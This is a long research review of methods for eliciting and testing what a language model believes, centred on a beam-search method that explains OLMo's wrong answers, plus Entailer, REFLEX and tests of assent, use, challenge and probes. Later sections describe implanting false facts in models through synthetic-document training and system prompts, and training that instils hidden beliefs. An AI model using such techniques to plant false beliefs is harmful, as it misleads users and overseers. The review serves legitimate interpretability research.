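$$\log P(b, y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(b_t \mid x, b_{<t}) + \log P(y \mid x, b)$$

The score $S_t$ contains only the current token's forward score. This affects comparisons only between texts with different beginnings, because tokens that follow the same partial text share the same earlier tokens. Suppose one kept text has a total log-probability of −3 and another has −9, and their next tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. If their backward scores and weights are equal, the second text gets a higher $S_t$ because its latest token is more likely. The first text scores much higher under the objective because it is still over 200 times more probable as a whole.

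This may only be loose notation. Niwa and colleagues also write ordinary beam search with the current token's probability alone, although beam search normally ranks texts by their running total, so their program may well add the earlier scores. If it doesn't, the effect on the final choice is large. They pick the belief with the highest final score, and at the last token the forward part of $S_t$ would be the log-probability of that token alone, which might be just a full stop. The plausibility of the rest of the sentence would have counted during the search, but not in the final comparison. The winner would then mostly be the text that makes the answer most likely, so an implausible belief such as "Swallows have gills" could win.

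If the program does use running totals, the forward score can instead outweigh the backward score. Over 20 tokens, the forward scores might add up to −30, while the backward score of an answer the model already favours is close to zero. The search would then tend towards short, ordinary sentences, as explained in the previous section. The two versions could easily return different beliefs for the same wrong answer, and the published formula does not show which one produced the gyrfalcon sentence.

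The weights also depart from the objective, which counts both terms equally. At the end of an explanation, with α at 0.3, doubling the probability of the answer raises the score as much as making the forward part about two and a half times more likely. So even an exhaustive search would not necessarily select the most probable explanation given the question and the answer. The weights can also differ between candidates at the same position, because $T$ depends on the length of each lookahead. At the fifth token, the forward weight is 0.50 for a candidate whose explanation ends up 10 tokens long and 0.56 for one that ends up 40 tokens long. If both have a forward score of −3 and a backward score of −0.5, the longer one scores 0.14 points lower only because of its length. Both distortions are small compared with the issue of the running total.

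### What the search costs

FBBS takes a lot of computation because it repeatedly completes sentences and then discards them. We can estimate how much it needs for a 20-token belief by assuming that the search keeps four texts from the start, every lookahead also ends at the twentieth token, and the computer stores earlier work, so each new token takes one model step.

Ordinary beam search with four texts then needs 4 × 20 = 80 steps. FBBS also starts 32 lookaheads at each position. Those at the first position add 19 tokens each, those at the second add 18, and so on down to zero, so the lookaheads take 32 × 190 = 6,080 steps. Scoring the answer after each of the 640 completions takes one more step per completion, because the model can process known words together. With the 80 steps of the basic search, the total is 6,800 steps, or 85 times as many as ordinary beam search. If $n$ = 8 means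 eight candidates in total rather than eight per kept text, the total is 1,760 steps, or 22 times as many.

This difference grows with the length of the explanation. Under the first set of assumptions, a 40-token explanation takes 165 times as much computation as ordinary beam search. Elapsed time increases by less, since a graphics processor can run the 32 lookaheads in parallel. A program could also skip one lookahead in eight, because the most likely token after any kept text is the one the previous lookahead already generated there.

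This much computation is manageable for research on small models. OLMo correctly answered 93.1 per cent of some 70,000 training questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions with free-form answers, and got about 4,800 wrong. Finding one candidate spurious belief and one candidate true belief for each error takes roughly 9,700 searches, or 66 million steps at the higher estimate. Running FBBS on every answer a model gives in daily use would be much harder to justify.

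FBBS has to look ahead to the end of the explanation, because it evaluates the answer that follows. If the search broke off at "The gyrfalcon is commonly found in the Middle", the model would give "Therefore" a low probability however good the explanation was. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) reports that a beam search looking only one, two or three tokens ahead beat ordinary beam search at translation and summarisation, but FBBS can't save time with such a short lookahead. Niwa and colleagues list a faster search as future work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published one or used FBBS in another study.

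### Which models it can read

Niwa and colleagues note that FBBS can in principle work with any model that provides likelihood scores. They used three open models of about seven billion parameters each: OLMo, Pythia and RedPajama. Anyone can download these models and use them to compute the probability of any text.

This requirement excludes models that a company offers only as a service that returns text. Some services also report probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each position. That could be enough for the forward scores, but the backward score needs the probability of one particular answer, which may be too unlikely to appear on that list. The service would also have to let the user start the model in the middle of a sentence, since every lookahead continues a half-written explanation. Someone could try to estimate the backward scores by sampling many answers after each completion,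 but with 640 completions per search and 100 samples each, a single belief would take 64,000 requests. In practice, outside researchers mostly could not run FBBS on a closed model, though the company that owns it could.

### Bidirectional Beam Search

The method most similar to FBBS is Bidirectional Beam Search, which Sun and colleagues developed for captions. It uses two recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. The search starts with a set of complete captions and goes over them repeatedly, first from left to right and then from right to left. At each position, it looks for the word that best fits the text on both sides, keeping the part it has not yet reached fixed.

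In one example, the search began with the caption "a woman in a man is holding a blue and orange kite". The first pass changed "a man" to "a hat" but left a stray extra "a". After the second, the caption read "a woman in a red shirt is holding a blue and orange kite". Captions usually stopped changing within one or two rounds.

When Sun and colleagues removed half the words from each caption, their method scored 4.26 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to the human caption. Ordinary left-to-right beam search scored 3.74. Running a separate beam search in each direction and taking the most likely result scored 4.15, so most of the gain came from having both networks.

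The method takes far fewer steps than FBBS. It needs two steps per token for each kept text in each round, so a 20-token text with four kept versions and two rounds takes 320 steps, compared with the 6,800 estimated above. It saves steps by assuming that the words after a given position depend only on the word at that position, not on earlier words. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. The assumption does little harm for captions, where the main difficulty is making the grammar fit at the edges of the gap. It would make the method fail for explanations, because whether "gyrfalcon" follows from a sentence about the Middle East and sandy plumage depends on the whole sentence, and very little on its last word. FBBS uses its extra steps to look ahead, so that it can score the answer after a complete explanation.

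The second network would also be a problem. Models such as OLMo only predict from left to right, so running backwards from the answer would require a separately trained model. That model would have its own parameters, so its text would partly reflect its own associations between gyrfalcons and deserts instead of OLMo's. FBBS avoids this by taking every score from the model under study.

Another alternative avoids both the second model and the lookahead by putting the ending in the model's input before it starts to write. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) used this method as a baseline for filling gaps in children's stories. (Its "belief state" is a summary of a text that helps to predict the rest, not a proposition the model considers true.) The baseline model reads the last part of the story, then the opening, and then an ordinary beam search with 120 paths writes the middle. Since the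 ending is in the input, every next-token probability depends on it, and no backward score is needed. Reading beliefs this way would take much less computation, but the model would then have "gyrfalcon" in its input from the first word of its explanation, which FBBS avoids.

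## Chains of propositions that the model checks itself

FBBS returns one short text, but many answers depend on several propositions together. In an example from Kassner and colleagues (2023), the question is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. The model answers yes for both, with more confidence for the spider. It supports the spider answer with two premises, the true one that rodents give live birth and the false one that a spider is a rodent.

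Suppose FBBS had to find a single sentence that leads from this question to "spider". It might only restate the answer, as in the example of the swallows' gills, or it might return "Rodents give live birth". That sentence is ordinary, so its forward scores should be good, and it could make "spider" a likely answer for a model that believes spiders are rodents. But the sentence is true and doesn't mention that belief, so someone checking it would find nothing to correct.

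The missing premise is also the more useful one for predicting other errors, because a model that classifies spiders as rodents should be wrong about their legs and fur too. FBBS could write both premises in the blank, but it is prompted to write a concise fact and its objective favours short texts.

### Searching over whole steps

Other methods search for a chain of reasoning one step at a time, where a step is a sentence or a line of calculation. They were designed mostly to produce more correct answers, so their criteria for a good step differ.

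*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) divides each reasoning step between two fine-tuned models. The first selects statements from a list supplied with the question, and can refer to them only by number, which keeps it from making up facts. The second receives the selected statements but not the question, and writes what follows from them. For example, given that runways are pathways for aeroplanes and that more pathways mean less congestion, the models can infer that an airport should build more runways. Another model scores each partial chain by how likely it is to label the latest step "correct", and a beam search keeps the highest-scoring chains. On artificial logic problems that need five steps, this search raised accuracy from 38.4 to 63.4 per cent.

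Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the answers depended on the supplied facts. They deleted the facts from the logic problems and left only the general rules, which made the problems impossible to solve. Their system's accuracy fell by 48.8 points, largely because it now replied that the answer was unknown. A comparison model that wrote a whole proof and then an answer lost only 4.3 points, so it had hardly been using the facts. This is good evidence that the system's answers depend on the supplied facts. But the facts came from the list, so the chains don't reveal what either model believed beforehand.

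Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, had the same model write each step and then rate it. The rating is the probability that the model picks the option for "correct" in a multiple-choice question about the step. For a chain of steps $s^1, s^2, \ldots$, the score is

$$\prod_t P(s^t)^{\lambda}\, C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $P$ is the probability of writing the step, given everything before it, and $C$ is the rating. In logarithms, each step contributes a weighted average, much as in FBBS, except that the rating takes the place of the answer's probability. With equal weights, the method raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Using only one of the two terms gave 74.5 or 77.1 per cent.

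The ratings worked much less well outside arithmetic. On commonsense questions, right and wrong answers got nearly the same scores. One question was whether the goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The model wrote that Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek, so she is not a combination of them. Both premises are true and the model rated the chain highly, but the expected answer is yes, because Freya is a goddess of both war and love. The gyrfalcon question comes from OpenBookQA, whose questions are more like these than like arithmetic.

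In *Deductive Beam Search*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate, smaller model to score whether a step follows from the question and the steps before it, instead of having the model rate its own steps. For training data, they damaged correct solutions to maths problems by swapping a number, jumping ahead to a later step, or inserting a line from another problem. On GSM8K, their search raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 22.0 to 31.2 per cent. When they ran Xie and colleagues' method on the same model, it scored 21.8 per cent, so the model's ratings of its own steps had not helped. With the more capable ChatGPT, self-ratings raised accuracy from 68.8 to 71.3 per cent, and the separate verifier raised it to 75.9.

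This kind of verifier would be little use for finding the fault in the spider answer. If a chain contains both premises, the conclusion that spiders give live birth follows from them, so the verifier should score it well. For some commonsense tests, Zhu and colleagues had the model recall relevant facts and then searched for reasoning based on them, without checking the facts.

| Method | Unit searched | Score used | Answer fixed in advance? | Model's assent checked? |
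|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBBS | One token | Probability of the token, and of the given answer after lookahead | Yes | No |
| Creswell and Shanahan | A selection of supplied facts and one inference | Probability that a trained model labels the step "correct" | No | No |
| Xie and colleagues | A sentence or line of code | Probability of the step, and the model's own rating of it | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | A sentence | A separate verifier's score for whether the step follows | No | No |

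### Entailer

To find the faulty premise about spiders, a method has to make the model write its premises out and then ask about each one. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that does this. It uses a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters, which they trained to write premises, judge statements and judge inferences. Suppose one of the candidate answers amounts to the claim that a suit of armour conducts electricity. Entailer proceeds as follows:

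1. It turns the question and the candidate answer into a statement, called the hypothesis: "A suit of armour conducts electricity."
2. It generates premises that together might entail the hypothesis, such as "A suit of armour is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity".
3. It queries itself about each premise and gets a score between 0 and 1 for its truth. It also scores whether the premises entail the hypothesis, regardless of whether they are true.
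4. It discards the whole set if any of these scores is below 0.5. Otherwise it multiplies them. In the most thorough setting, it tries six sets of premises for the original hypothesis and keeps the one with the highest product.
5. It treats each premise as a new hypothesis and looks for premises that support it, down to a maximum depth of three.
6. It does the same for the other candidate answers and chooses the one with the highest-scoring proof.

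The score of a proof of hypothesis $H$ from premises $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ is

$$s_r(H) = s_e \prod_i s(p_i)$$

where $s_e$ is the entailment score and $s(p_i)$ is either the model's direct score for a premise or the score of its best proof, whichever is higher.

Entailer was in fact unsure about the armour and confident about both premises. With invented numbers, the direct score might be 0.60, the premises might score 0.98 and 0.99, and the entailment 0.97. The proof then scores 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.94, so the model is more confident in the conclusion when it reasons from the premises than when asked directly. Next, Entailer might try to prove that armour is made of metal from "Armour is made of steel" (0.96) and "Steel is a metal" (0.99), with an entailment score of 0.98. This proof scores 0.93, below the direct score of 0.98, so Entailer drops the extra layer. The chain stops at propositions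 whose direct scores are higher than those of any proof the model can find for them.

The self-query filter is needed because the model will generate a proof of almost anything. An early version without the filter generated a proof that a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Tafjord and colleagues collected thousands of such proofs of wrong answers, paid people to mark the false premises and bad inferences, and trained Entailer on these labels. The training improved the filter, but it also means that when Entailer rejects "Animals have six legs", the rejection may come from what the original T5 model had learned or from the annotators' labels.

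Entailer's answers were at least as accurate when it used proofs as when it answered directly. On OpenBookQA, both methods were right 75.2 per cent of the time. On QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, proofs were right 75.4 per cent of the time and direct answers 74.1 per cent. Six people from the researchers' institute also read explanations of 100 correct answers. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 per cent of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34 per cent of the explanations from an earlier system, Macaw. They judged about 90 per cent of Entailer's premises to be correct.

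These figures look less impressive next to an outside check. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, had three students examine the proofs that a much smaller version of Entailer gave for its answers to 50 questions, including those it got wrong. They found that 72.8 per cent of the facts were true, 48.0 per cent of the steps were valid, and only 24 per cent of the proofs were sound throughout. Entailer is supposed to discard any step that fails its own check, so the smaller model's check evidently missed many invalid steps.

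The false facts are less of a problem than the invalid steps. Someone who wants to read a model's beliefs hopes to find false premises that it accepts, since these might explain its mistakes. Tafjord and colleagues looked at 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong when it used a proof but right when it answered directly, and traced a third of the errors to a false belief. In one, Entailer accepted that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water. Another fifth of the errors involved near-tautologies, in which a premise repeated the hypothesis in slightly different words. The self-query can't catch these, because a model that accepts the hypothesis will usually accept a paraphrase of it.

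Hong and colleagues' own system took its facts from a fixed collection and simulated where each possible step would lead before choosing one. Nearly half of its proofs were sound. With the same budget, looking ahead gave 67.7 per cent correct answers and beam search gave 64.2 per cent, which supports the idea behind lookahead in FBBS. But because the facts came from the collection, these proofs are weak evidence of what the model believes.

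### Repairing contradictions

Entailer treats each proof separately, so the model can accept premises in one proof that contradict what it accepts in another. BeliefBank, the 2021 system behind the swallow example, stored a model's answers and used a solver to find and change those that conflicted. People had to supply the rules linking one proposition to another. In REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues had the model generate these rules itself.

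REFLEX uses Entailer to build a graph of statements and rules for each question. Each statement has a label (true or false) and the model's confidence in that label, and each rule has its own confidence. The statements include every answer option, the premises for each option, the premises for those premises, and the negation of every statement. Other rules require at least one option to be true and penalize more than one being true. The average graph has more than 350 nodes.

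The labels often conflict. A solver then looks for the cheapest way to restore order, where changing a label costs the confidence in that label, and breaking a rule costs the confidence in that rule:

$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{\text{changed labels}} c_s + \sum_{\text{broken rules}} c_r$$

In a small part of one real graph, for a question about what happens when you heat ice, the model accepted that heating ice makes it melt and that melting results in a puddle. It also accepted that these two statements entail a third, that heating ice will leave a puddle. But when asked about the third statement directly, it answered no.

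Suppose that the model's raw confidence was 0.99 in the first label, 0.95 in the second, 0.80 in the third and 0.98 in the rule. These numbers are invented. Raw scores tend to bunch up near 0 and 1, so REFLEX spreads them out, turning a statement's score $c$ into $e^{9(c-1)}$ and a rule's into $1.02\,e^{36(c-1)}$. The possible repairs then cost:

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Deny that heating ice makes it melt | 0.91 |
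| Deny that melting results in a puddle | 0.64 |
| Keep all three labels and break the rule | 0.50 |
| Accept that heating ice will leave a puddle | 0.17 |

Every other repair changes more than one label and has a higher penalty than the repair in the last row. The solver therefore labels the puddle statement true, as it did in the full graph, where this corrected the model's answer. If the model had labeled that statement false with a confidence of 0.95, changing the label would have carried a penalty of 0.64. Violating the rule would then have had the lowest penalty, and REFLEX would have removed the rule from the graph.

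Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by taking the rules whose premises the model accepted and calculating how often it also accepted the conclusion. They tested REFLEX on OpenBookQA, QuaRTz and EntailmentBank, a set of science questions.

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
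| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The solver's task is to avoid broken rules, so the rise in consistency is expected. Accuracy hardly changed. Consistent beliefs can all be wrong, and a confident mistake can overturn a correct belief. In one case, the model correctly labeled as false the claim that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it assigned high confidence to the claims that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct label to true.

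The results for Entailer and REFLEX come from a model that is now several generations old, and in 2023 Kassner and colleagues had not yet tried REFLEX on larger general-purpose models. A current model probably contradicts itself less. Smolin and Wilder's 2026 experiment suggests this, since one number predicted most of a capable model's replies about an event. But the experiment used different framings of the same question, so a model could pass that test and still fail to draw conclusions from its own premises.

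### What the chains explain

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains faithful, meaning that the answer follows from the chain, and truthful, meaning that the model accepts what the chain states. The chains are faithful by construction, because Entailer always gives the answer with the highest-scoring proof. If a user could get it to reject a premise, the proof would lose its score, and Entailer might change its answer. Tafjord and colleagues imagine a user who asks whether a magnet attracts a penny. The system answers that it does, because pennies are copper and copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic, and the system changes its answer.

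Neither system shows how the model reaches an answer when it doesn't use the proofs. Kassner and colleagues claim faithfulness only for REFLEX as a whole, not for the internal reasoning of its language model.

Entailer's results suggest that its direct and proof-based answers can differ a good deal. The two were equally accurate on the 500 test questions from OpenBookQA, but on 51 of them only the direct answer was right. If that count comes from the same setting, only the proof-based answer was right on another 51, so the two answers differed on at least a fifth of the questions. When Tafjord and colleagues let the system choose whichever answer it was more confident in, 16.8 per cent of its choices were not the answer with the best proof.

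Even when the two answers agree, the proof may have played no part in the direct answer, because a model can hold a belief without using it. In the ice question, for example, the model accepted both premises and the inference but denied the conclusion, so it did not reach its denial by combining those beliefs.

Hong and colleagues' comparison with larger models gives another reason for caution. They asked the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to write out a proof with each answer. It answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 14 per cent of the 50 proofs that the students checked were sound. Most of its correct answers therefore cannot have depended on a sound written proof.

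Entailer's self-query would still be a useful addition to FBBS. After the search returned the sentence about gyrfalcons, someone could prompt OLMo to answer separately whether gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and whether they blend into Saharan sand. This would take a few short queries, compared with the thousands of model steps in the search. If either answer was no, that part of the sentence would fail even the weaker test of a held belief, and there would be little reason to call it a spurious belief. If both were yes, the sentence would remain a candidate, though it would still be unclear whether a yes amounts to belief.

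## Whether the model holds what it states

FBBS never evaluates Γ, the function that determines whether the model considers a proposition true. It only measures how likely a piece of text is, and the prompt makes belief-like text likely. Because the prompt introduces the text as a "concise fact", "Gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East" is a far more natural continuation than "I don't know where gyrfalcons live". In a footnote, Niwa and colleagues say they chose the word "fact" because the text is information that the model itself considers true, which is what a test would have to establish.

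Suppose someone ran the search on the camouflage question four times, once for each option. The results might look like this (the sentences are invented):

| Answer in the prompt | Text in the blank |
|---|---|
| Koala | Koalas have dusty fur that makes them the hardest animals to see in the Sahara |
| Horned viper | Horned vipers have sandy scales that make them the hardest animals to see in the Sahara |
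| Gyrfalcon | Gyrfalcons have pale feathers that make them the hardest animals to see in the Sahara |
| Sloth | Sloths move so slowly that they are the hardest animals to see in the Sahara |

At most one of these sentences can be true, so OLMo could not consistently hold all four. FBBS would still return each of them as the best text for its answer. It would presumably give the koala a lower score than the gyrfalcon, but that wouldn't show that OLMo believes the gyrfalcon sentence. If OLMo tends to choose option C, "gyrfalcon" is a likely answer after almost any sentence, which raises the score of every explanation that ends in "gyrfalcon".

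Evidence that OLMo holds the sentence therefore has to come from outside the fill-in prompt. There are five kinds, and each has a weakness.

### Assent and consistency

A self-query like Entailer's tests whether the model agrees with one wording of a statement. A stricter test, which models often fail, uses several paraphrases, includes negations, and changes the order of the answer options. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews experiments with political statements in which paraphrases changed models' replies, sometimes from agreement to disagreement. Larger models were more consistent but still sensitive to wording. If OLMo agrees both that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and that they are rare there, its first "yes" shows only a tendency to agree.

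A model can pass this test while believing very little of what it states. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents about a false fact and varied how much the documents differed. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. Failing the test is also inconclusive, because the model may just handle the word "not" badly.

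The second criterion is consistency with related statements. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is weaker than it looks. They measure this with a stability score for each believed proposition $P$:

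$$\gamma(P) = \text{share of statements } x \text{ for which } P(P \text{ is true} \mid x) > t$$

Here $x$ runs through all the other test statements that the model does not reject, and $t$ is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. The researchers estimated the probabilities with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and here labels a statement true, false or neither. In 12 models, a statement's probability alone typically explained only 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in its stability. The researchers then challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject area.

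The score is a flawed test of consistency because most of the statements $x$ have no bearing on $P$. Whether Surat is in India, for example, is irrelevant to a claim about Oslo. A low score may mean that any preceding text disturbs the model's representation of $P$, even when no two beliefs conflict. A more general objection is that people hold inconsistent beliefs all the time. Someone can believe that whales are mammals and, when caught off guard, deny that whales produce milk. A test that required full consistency would imply that people have hardly any beliefs.

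### Use in other tasks

A person who believes that cakes bake at 450 °F will set the oven to 450 °F without being asked about the temperature. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a language model would use false facts in this way. They implanted 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the model's parameters, and training on synthetic documents. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the cake temperature, they had the model write code for a smart oven and asked it about safety rules in bakery kitchens. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. System prompts and synthetic documents made the model use most of the false facts, while direct edits mostly failed.

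A belief can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to its content. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions came from someone with a single belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable, but the belief was almost never mentioned. On factual questions that the models had answered correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief.

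A model can use a proposition while only pretending that it is true, which is a problem for this criterion. Slocum and colleagues told Llama to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on open-ended questions about the claim, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A prompt that states a fact and fixes the answer could easily have the same effect.

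### Stability under challenge

Prompting and training on documents both did well on use, but they differed under scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find errors in a passage that repeated the false fact. The prompted models often gave the fact up, as they did in the earlier four-turn debates. The models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference.

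In the gravity example, the trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say which reply reflects the model's belief. Under the strict definition used here, a proposition that the model accepts in one task and rejects in another is not a held belief.

Stubbornness is not a sign of belief in itself, since a sensible believer gives way to good evidence and ignores irrelevant remarks. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two older OpenAI models for this. They asked each model trivia questions, added different kinds of evidence, and recorded how confident it said it was in its answer:

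| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Supports the right answer | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Belongs to another question | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Evidence about another question lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 14 points, though it should have had no effect. Conflicting evidence lowered it by only three points. GPT-4o responded slightly more to the conflicting evidence, but the unrelated evidence also lowered its confidence.

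Newer open models have a similar weakness. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) showed 21 models 100 made-up statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", before asking whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect. A claim about Norminsk gives no reason to doubt the location of a real city such as Surat, so a model that changes its answer may have taken the made-up statements as a cue about what kind of answer to give. A challenge test should therefore compare the effects of relevant evidence and irrelevant text.

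### Internal representation

The fifth criterion is whether the model internally represents the proposition the same way it represents things it plainly treats as true. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements of general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd ones, the probe mostly labelled the implanted facts true and the facts they had replaced false. But it did the same for the prompted models, whose apparent beliefs had collapsed in debate. A probe can evidently label a proposition true even when the model doesn't hold it as a belief.

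In a harder version of the test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell false from true, always testing them on a topic left out of the training. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible ones, which were all the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five false events set before then. Catching a falsehood does not show that the model disbelieves it, however. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on this difference.

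### Belief or fitting text

A dispute about what belief would mean for a language model underlies these tests. Smolin and Wilder use a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The definition does not require any particular structure inside the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also takes a view of this kind, and contrasts it with the representational view, on which a believer needs an internal structure that stands for the proposition.

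Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the best evidence so far that the predictive view applies to current models. It covers 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the secret werewolves. Models must give a probability in response to some of the 16 prompts and a decision in response to others. Several of the decision prompts pose the same problem in different words. A rule to screen a patient if the risk is at least 20 per cent, a bet that wins four points or loses one, and a warning that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test should all lead to the same choice.

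Each case gets a single degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The chance that the model says yes to decision $j$ has to follow from it:

$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case. The formula is deliberately rigid, because a more flexible one could encode almost any behaviour in $z$. Under this formula, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely.

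For the capable models, $z$ explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in held-out replies. Predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula in two areas and tested it in the third. For the best models, asking for the probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of $z$. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plot it.

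They also had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. This matters for FBBS because it shows that a model can acquire a belief, in the predictive sense, from its own text. Once OLMo has written that gyrfalcons blend into Saharan sand, it may go on to behave as if this were true, even if it held no such belief when it first picked the bird.

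A sceptic can accept these numbers and still deny that models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Language models learn to produce text that fits its context. The profile of a 70-year-old patient implies much the same estimate however the question is worded, so a good predictor of human writing should give coherent replies. The experiment also supplied the relevant information in every prompt, so it did not test facts stored in the parameters, such as where a bird lives.

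The sceptic's account explains the retractions after made-up statements very well. It explains less well why the models trained on synthetic documents defended a false baking temperature when the context gave them an opportunity to retract it. The sceptic can reply that the training changed which text fits a context. But if a proposition fits every context, including those that contradict it, calling it a belief predicts the same behaviour in fewer words. That is enough for anticipating OLMo's next mistake about falcons, but no experiment described here addresses whether OLMo believes things in the way a person does.

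A study of Moore's paradox suggests that simply asking a model whether it believes what it has just said would give little evidence of what it believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences of this type about 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", always spoken by a character named Robin. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do.

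Whether the models accepted the sentence also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, she reads the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment, so the combination makes sense. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

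But the models did not seem to reach this answer by thinking about Robin's beliefs. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked the models what Robin would say in each. Separately, they asked which situations could have led her to say the paradoxical sentence. The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. With reasoning switched on, the models still selected 27 to 58 per cent of the situations in which their other answers implied that Robin would never say the sentence. The reasoning often mentioned Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

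The study is about Robin's statements, not the models' own, so it applies to OLMo only by analogy. Still, a model that has learned the rule could follow "Gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East" with "and I believe that" just to avoid odd-sounding text. The worksheet also resembles the fill-in prompt. The exercise requires Robin to say that the gate is closed, and OLMo may have written the sentence about sand because its prompt required it.

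### A protocol for the gyrfalcon sentence

The sentence's two claims about the bird's range and its camouflage again need separate checks. Each claim goes through the five tests in new conversations that mention neither the camouflage question nor OLMo's answer. The table shows the tests for the first claim.

| Test | What to give OLMo | What would support a held belief |
|---|---|---|
| Assent | Twenty wordings, half of them negated, with the answer options shuffled | It affirms the claim and rejects the negations |
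| Consistency | "Wild gyrfalcons breed mainly in the Arctic"; "Gyrfalcons cannot stand desert heat" | It rejects both |
| Use | "To photograph wild gyrfalcons, she booked a flight to" | Middle Eastern places are likelier than Greenland or Iceland |
| Challenge | A bird guide's account of the range; separately, a list of made-up statements | The guide changes its answers more than the list does |
| Representation | A probe trained on statements about other animals | The probe labels the claim true |

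The wording needs care because falconers in the Gulf states keep captive gyrfalcons, so the birds are in a sense found in the Middle East. OLMo's training data may well mention them. If OLMo answers yes to "Gyrfalcons are found in the Middle East" and no to "Wild gyrfalcons breed in the Middle East", both answers are correct and the elicited sentence expressed the facts badly.

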